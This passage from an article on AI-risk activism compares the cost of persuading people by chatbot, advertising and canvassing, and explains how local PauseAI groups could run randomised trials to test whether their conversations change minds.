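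Friends probably take less effort to recruit than strangers. A commenter on *Gears for political races* sent about 20 messages inviting people to come canvassing, and seven friends joined, bringing three more people with them. Some of them canvassed for longer than the commenter, who had done 40 hours. PauseAI also tells organisers that their best volunteers will often be people they already know. But organisers have a limited number of friends, and a table reaches people whom nobody in the group would otherwise have met.

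### What a changed mind costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by ordinary campaign advertising. These estimates depend heavily on a few assumptions.

In the researchers' first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for lower college fees for unauthorised immigrants by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. For the chatbot, Chen and colleagues assumed that all 5 points would carry over to real life. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to it:

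| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Online advertisements, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Online advertisements and a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Each price in the last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05. For advertisements, typing a single message counted as a conversation.

For video advertising, Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive outside the experiment, which leaves 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. At $50 per 1,000 viewings, that comes to $100 per person persuaded. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 experts, whose median was 14%. Using the median lowers the cost to about $7 and makes advertising far cheaper than the chatbot. The calculation also combines the effect of a three-minute video with the price of ordinary YouTube advertisements.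 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently. By "persuaded" they mean that someone changed their opinion on one policy, although they sometimes call this a vote.

If a volunteer's time is valued at $15 an hour, conversations cost about $50 per lasting change if the effect is 15 points and $250 if it is 3 points, excluding leaflets and a stall. The price of advertising falls within that range, but the range is too wide for the comparison to be informative. A better reason to choose conversations is that a volunteer can ask for something at the end and remember who said yes.

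Another rough cost estimate comes from PauseAI UK's accounts. The group spends about £100,000 a year and has about 100 people who reliably turn up, or about £1,000 a year for each. The true cost of keeping a participant is lower, because the money also pays for lobbying and conferences.

### What outings do to volunteers

Canvassing can change the canvassers' own attitudes. In 2022 Kalla and Broockman reported on three campaigns, two about immigration and one about the 2020 presidential election, in which activists had long conversations with people who disagreed with them. The activists became less hostile towards the other party. AI risk divides people less neatly by party, so volunteers may be less hostile to begin with, but they could still learn more about what other people worry about.

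Outings are also practice for harder conversations. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI US conference in Washington, describes a young volunteer whose hands were shaking when he went into a meeting with his representative's office, and who came out "gushing and proud". The writer thought the protest outside Congress attracted little attention but helped the people there to see themselves as a group. Volunteers can gain these benefits even when no passer-by changes their mind, though other group activities might provide some of them too.

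The work can wear people out. Bores's canvassers stood in temperatures above 90°F (32°C) for two to four hours at a time, and *Gears for political races* calls the work "draining and thankless". Volunteers who judge themselves by changed minds may find it especially discouraging. At the cautious rate of one lasting change in 17 hours, a volunteer would need five or six outings to change one mind and would never know whose it was. Counting conversations and invitations gives them progress they can see. PauseAI recommends social events, jobs that suit each person, and steady recruitment so that the group can survive when some people lose interest.

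### Distress, and looking like cranks

There seems to be no research on how conversations about AI extinction risk affect strangers' moods. Most people in the traveller's interviews discussed extinction with little emotion, so severe distress is probably uncommon. But a volunteer can't know whether a visitor has an anxiety disorder or was recently bereaved. If somebody looks upset, the volunteer should stop persuading, say that informed people disagree about the danger, and not ask for a sign-up, because frightened people may sign up for things they don't want. Volunteers should also avoid starting this conversation with children.

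Fear may not even help recruitment. The Bores canvasser thought people would lose motivation if the conversation was about everyone dying soon. A specific request might make the fear easier to bear by giving the person something to do, but this is also untested.

An outing could most easily lose its benefits by putting off people who never stop. Suppose 300 people an hour walk past a table where conversations change 0.18 minds an hour. If just one passer-by in 1,700 sees the sign and decides that AI risk is a subject for cranks, that cancels the gain. The sign could also add to the gain if one in 1,700 goes home and reads about the subject, but the people at the table wouldn't see either effect.

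PauseAI UK tries to reduce the risk with a measured tone, positive images and strict neutrality between political parties. It considers its many first-time activists an advantage because they make the movement look ordinary. A local group could easily check how it comes across by asking a few people who don't care about AI to walk past the table and say bluntly what sort of people they thought were running it.

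## Testing whether an outing changed minds

A group can ask a few blunt friends how its table looks, but it needs other evidence to learn whether its conversations there change anyone's mind. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer from a small PauseAI chapter finds the metrics of advocacy "vaguer" than those in a day job in IT automation. This is partly because the things volunteers can count most easily are the weakest evidence of persuasion.

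| Measure, weakest first | What a good result shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflets given out | Volunteers kept working | People took leaflets to be polite |
| Scans of a code | Some people were curious | Existing supporters scanned it |
| Sign-ups | Some people want to hear more | They already agreed |
| Ratings before and after a talk | People gave the volunteer a new answer | Politeness |
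| The same question weeks later, from someone else | The new answer lasted | Events in the news |
| Randomised comparison with delayed follow-up | The talk made the difference | Luck, or people dropping out unevenly |

This order applies only to changed minds. A group that mainly wants recruits should count how many people come to a second meeting.

Delayed follow-up without a comparison group can be more informative than it looks when little else happens in the meantime, but it is useless when other events could have changed people's minds. A group that questioned people in June 2026 and again in August might have found them more worried, but the Hugging Face break-in happened in between and could have worried even people who had never met a volunteer.

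### A question that people misheard

In the survey of 101 people in New York and New Jersey, some who hated AI seemed to oppose "limits on developing more powerful AI" because they missed the words "limits on". An earlier version said "controls on", and at least one person thought it meant politicians would get control of the AI systems. The volunteer eventually read the phrase out twice.

The question also asked about voting for a politician, so the answers mixed distrust of politicians with opinions about limits. The volunteer would now probably ask about a law instead: "Should the law stop companies from building AI that is more powerful than today's?" This would be harder to misunderstand. Reading it to ten strangers and asking each to repeat it in their own words would soon expose any remaining problem.

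An interviewer who hears a contradictory answer will want to explain the question again. If they do this only when the answer goes against the cause, they correct the mistakes that count against it and leave the rest in the results. The interviewer should explain the question again to everyone or to nobody.

Misheard questions also make a real effect harder to find. Suppose a talk raises support for limits by 5 percentage points, but one person in five mishears and gives the opposite of their real answer. The measured gap shrinks to 3 points, and a trial needs nearly three times as many people to detect it.

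### Ratings collected by the persuader

In 2015 and 2016, Planned Parenthood's campaign arm in Maine sent canvassers to talk to voters about abortion. The canvassers asked each voter to rate their support for abortion access from 0 to 10 at the start and end of the conversation. The organisation reported that the share of voters whose ratings moved rose from 16% in the first autumn to 55% by August 2016.

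Kraushar (2017), in *The Message, Medium and Messenger*, checked the records and found a smaller change. Of the 525 voters with both ratings, 80 (15%) gave a higher rating the second time, 10 gave a lower one and 435 did not change. Leaving out people who began at 10 and stayed there raises the 15% to about 26%. Even for the summer of 2016, the same calculation gives only 32%. Kraushar suspected that the 55% came from errors in the data, or from counting people whose ratings had fallen.

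These percentages don't measure persuasion, because the canvassers collected both ratings themselves and had no comparison group. Kraushar acknowledges that some voters may just have been polite and that nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The organisation counted 618 conversations, but 93 of them did not produce a complete pair of ratings. Some of those people had ended the conversation early, so the average leaves out some of the people least likely to have been persuaded.

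Planned Parenthood of Northern New England later took part in a randomised trial with 1,034 voters, in which canvassers matched their arguments to each voter's moral values. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* reports large effects on people's interest in taking action, but only "some evidence" of changes in policy attitudes. The conversations had changed since 2016, so the trial doesn't directly test the old ratings, but it does show how much less certain a result can look with a comparison group.

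People who work on AI risk have used the same weak measure. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that discusses AI risk and then asks users how far it changed their minds. Some gave it 0 out of 10 because they were already convinced, so a 0 could mean either that the chatbot failed to persuade someone or that they already agreed. The maker also worried about selection effects, since users who rate the chatbot may differ from those who don't.

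### A trial, step by step

*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) describes a design that avoids most of these problems and reports a trial of it on conversations about abortion in Los Angeles. A local AI group could use the same design.

The group first publicly posts its main question, the number of people it hopes to reach and how it will analyse the answers. Otherwise it could try ten analyses and report only the one with the most favourable result.

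It then finds someone else to run the surveys, ideally a university researcher. In the Los Angeles trial, the surveys came from the University of California, Berkeley, while the canvassers introduced themselves as volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. The researcher writes to people on a public list, such as registered voters, and invites them to take an online survey that includes a few questions about AI among dozens on other subjects.

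For the people who answer, a computer randomly picks either a conversation about AI or a placebo conversation, perhaps about recycling. Everyone in a household gets the same subject. Sorting people by how worried they already are and randomising within each level helps ensure that neither group starts out more worried.

Before mentioning the subject, the volunteer checks the name of the person at the door and records them as reached. More people may end the conversation when they hear it is about extinction than when they hear it is about recycling, so if the volunteer recorded only those who stayed, the AI group would lose its least sympathetic members. The same volunteers should hold both kinds of conversation, because a more likeable recycling team could hide the effect of the AI conversation.

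The researcher emails a survey to everyone who was reached, including anyone who refused to talk, after one week and again after three months. In Los Angeles, 81% answered after one week and 79% after five weeks. If the AI talk annoys sceptics so much that they ignore the later surveys, the remaining respondents will be more worried on average than the full group. The researcher can use the first survey to check whether sceptics in one group have stopped responding.

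The trial includes only people who answer surveys. When Broockman and colleagues recruited a national sample this way, 59% had a college degree, compared with 34% of registered voters in a weighted national survey. Repeated questions could also make people guess which answers the researchers want. The Los Angeles trial offers some reassurance, because it found no effect on abortion attitudes even though people had as much opportunity to give those answers as they would in a trial about AI.

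A group that runs a table can adapt the design. Volunteers replace the extinction sign with an invitation to discuss a public issue for ten minutes. Each person who stops answers the researcher's survey on a tablet and leaves an email address. The volunteer then opens the next numbered envelope to see which subject to discuss. This is much cheaper than visiting homes, but it tests a conversation without the usual sign. People may also connect the survey with the conversation because one comes so soon after the other.

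### How many conversations it takes

A trial can miss a real effect through bad luck. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, this gives:

people needed in each group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

A test needs about 2,450 completed follow-ups in each group to detect an effect of d = 0.08, the size Kalla and Broockman found for deep canvassing on immigration. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many.

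Surveying people before the conversation as well as after it reduces the number of people needed. Most of the difference between two people's worry about AI was there before anyone spoke to them, and a researcher who knows each person's first answer can subtract much of it. If r is the correlation between people's first and later answers, the study needs only (1 − r²) times as many people as it would without the first survey. At r = 0.8 that is 36%, or about 880 people per group.

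One question won't usually give a correlation as high as 0.8. In the Los Angeles trial, single questions about abortion had an average correlation of 0.5 from one survey to the next, which would reduce the number of people needed by only a quarter. Combining many questions into one score raised the correlation to 0.9. Opinions about AI are probably less settled than opinions about abortion, so 0.8 may be optimistic even with several questions.

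Averaged over both follow-ups, the trial's 95% range for the effect ran from about −0.19 to 0.13 without the earlier answers, which left room for a useful effect. Using those answers narrowed the range to between about −0.08 and 0.04, which left hardly any room for the script to have helped.

Volunteers also have to find people at home. If one door in five opens, they must knock on 12,250 doors to reach the 2,450 people needed in each group, provided that everyone reached completes the follow-up. Without a placebo conversation, the comparison has to include people who never answered. This makes the average effect a fifth as large, so the number needed is multiplied by five squared, to 61,250 per group.

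| Doors that open | Doors per group, with placebo | With placebo and a first survey (r = 0.8) | Without placebo or first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 7,350 | 2,640 | 22,050 |
| 1 in 5 | 12,250 | 4,400 | 61,250 |
| 1 in 8 | 19,600 | 7,040 | 156,800 |

Canvassers in the trials that Broockman and colleagues reviewed reached 17% to 36% of the people they tried to contact. Ordinary campaigns can reach a smaller share. The Assembly reports that one North Carolina group had about 14,500 conversations at 114,000 doors in 2024, or roughly one for every eight doors.

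Without a placebo, volunteers can skip the comparison homes, but they have to knock on 61,250 doors instead of 24,500, and researchers have to survey all 122,500 people. Nickerson showed in *Scalable protocols offer efficient design for field experiments* (2005) that a placebo saves visits whenever fewer than half the people can be reached.

### What one group can find out

Few local groups could recruit 880 people for each half of a trial. The table shows the smallest effect that smaller trials have an 80% chance of detecting.

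| Completed follow-ups per group | Smallest d, without a first survey | Smallest d, with one (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 880 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

A trial with 200 people on each side and a good first survey could just about detect an effect as large as the one in Miami, the most successful of the deep canvassing trials described earlier. With 100 on each side, it could probably detect only a larger effect. If such a trial finds nothing, the group can rule out a very large effect, but its talk could easily still have an effect of 0.08.

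Even 100 people on each side takes a lot of work. If 80% of people answer the follow-up, the group needs 250 conversations. If one door in five leads to a conversation, it needs 1,250 people who have taken the first survey, and if 5% of letters get a reply, it has to send 25,000 letters. At the 35 cents a letter that Broockman and colleagues paid in 2016, the mailing costs $8,750. The same calculation for 880 people on each side gives 220,000 letters and $77,000. Volunteers would also spend about 370 hours talking, half of that with the comparison group about recycling.

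These rates aren't unusually low. In Los Angeles, 42,624 letters led to 1,982 completed first surveys. Canvassers then reached 699 people at the door, and 566 answered a survey a week later. People's Action wrote to 460,000 voters in 2020, asked them to take two surveys before the calls, and completed 695 phone conversations. A university could save most of the cost by emailing its own students, but the result would then apply only to students.

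Pooling results across cities is the realistic way to look for small effects. Nine cities with about 100 people on each side would together reach 880 per side. If all 50 or so local groups of PauseAI US took part, each would need 18 per side. Election research offers a precedent. J-PAL describes trials of door-to-door canvassing in six American cities during the 2001 local elections, which measured the effect on turnout.

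Every city would have to use the same script, questions and follow-up dates, and hold both AI and recycling conversations. If Boston held all the AI conversations and Denver all the recycling ones, nobody could separate the effect of the conversation from the differences between the cities. One researcher can calculate the gap between the two groups' answers within each city and then average the gaps.

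### Cheaper trials

A group can test two leaflets against each other for almost nothing. It prints a different QR code on each version, links both codes to the same web page and shuffles the leaflets into one pile, so that volunteers can't give the better-looking version to friendlier people. *Mode 3* already recommends codes that organisers can track for each event, so some groups would need only a second code.

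The comparison still takes a lot of leaflets. If 1% of people scan one version and 2% scan the other, the group needs to hand out about 2,300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take 46 outings at 100 leaflets each. The leaflet that gets more people to look at a web page may not be the one that persuades more of them.

Another option is to randomise days or sites. The group lists eight similar days, draws four from a hat and sets up its table only on those. On all eight days, somebody with no visible connection to the group stands further down the path and asks passers-by about several campus issues, including AI. The advantage over every other design here is that the survey includes people who saw the sign, decided the volunteers were cranks and kept walking. But most people surveyed won't have talked to a volunteer, so any average effect will be tiny.

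People questioned on the same day also resemble each other. They have seen the same headlines, sat the same exams and walked through the same rain. Statisticians allow for this with a simple adjustment:

inflation in the sample needed = 1 + (people per day − 1) × correlation within a day

With 100 people a day and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance is inflated by a factor of 2.98. Those 100 people provide about as much information as 34 people questioned on separate days. Adding more people to the same day soon stops helping, so the group has to add days.

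Very short trials can't give a clear answer, however many people they include. With six days, three of them with a table, there are 20 possible draws from the hat. Even if worry was higher on all three table days than on any other day, chance alone would produce a split that complete, in one direction or the other, in 2 of the 20 draws, or 10%, which is twice the usual 5% limit. With eight days, four of them with a table, there are 70 possible draws, and the chance falls to about 3%. The same students may also pass on both kinds of day, so a conversation on Tuesday could affect Thursday's survey answers. Separate campuses avoid this and are better if the group has access to enough of them.

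### Consent, privacy and disappointing results

Making a survey seem unrelated to a later visit hides its purpose from the people who take it. Researchers accept this because people who know the purpose may change their answers, but an ethics committee should decide whether it is justified. The Berkeley researchers had a committee's approval. A group without a university partner should tell people that it is studying conversations about public issues, and accept that some answers will be less reliable.

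Researchers can write an honest consent form without naming the subject. They can tell participants that the study is about how opinions change, and that they will learn its full purpose at the end and can then withdraw their answers. Volunteers should identify themselves at the door and let people end the conversation at any time. The trial should include only adults.

The researcher should keep the survey answers and give volunteers only names, addresses and the assigned subject. A canvasser who knows how worried a person said they were will talk to them differently. The group must not add survey addresses to its mailing list, because people gave them for another purpose. After the last survey, the researcher can delete the names and publish the anonymous answers.

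Efficient trial designs also have an ethical advantage, because they expose fewer people to a frightening talk that may not work. Broockman and colleagues estimate that a traditional trial would have needed to reach about 46,000 voters to match the precision of theirs, which would have taken the volunteers more than a decade.

Before it starts, the group should promise to publish whatever it finds, because publishing only successes would exaggerate the effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.08 and many groups each run a trial with 100 people on each side and a good first survey. Only estimates of about 0.17 or more would count as statistically significant successes. If groups published only those, every published estimate would be at least twice the true effect, and volunteers elsewhere would use those estimates to plan their own outings.
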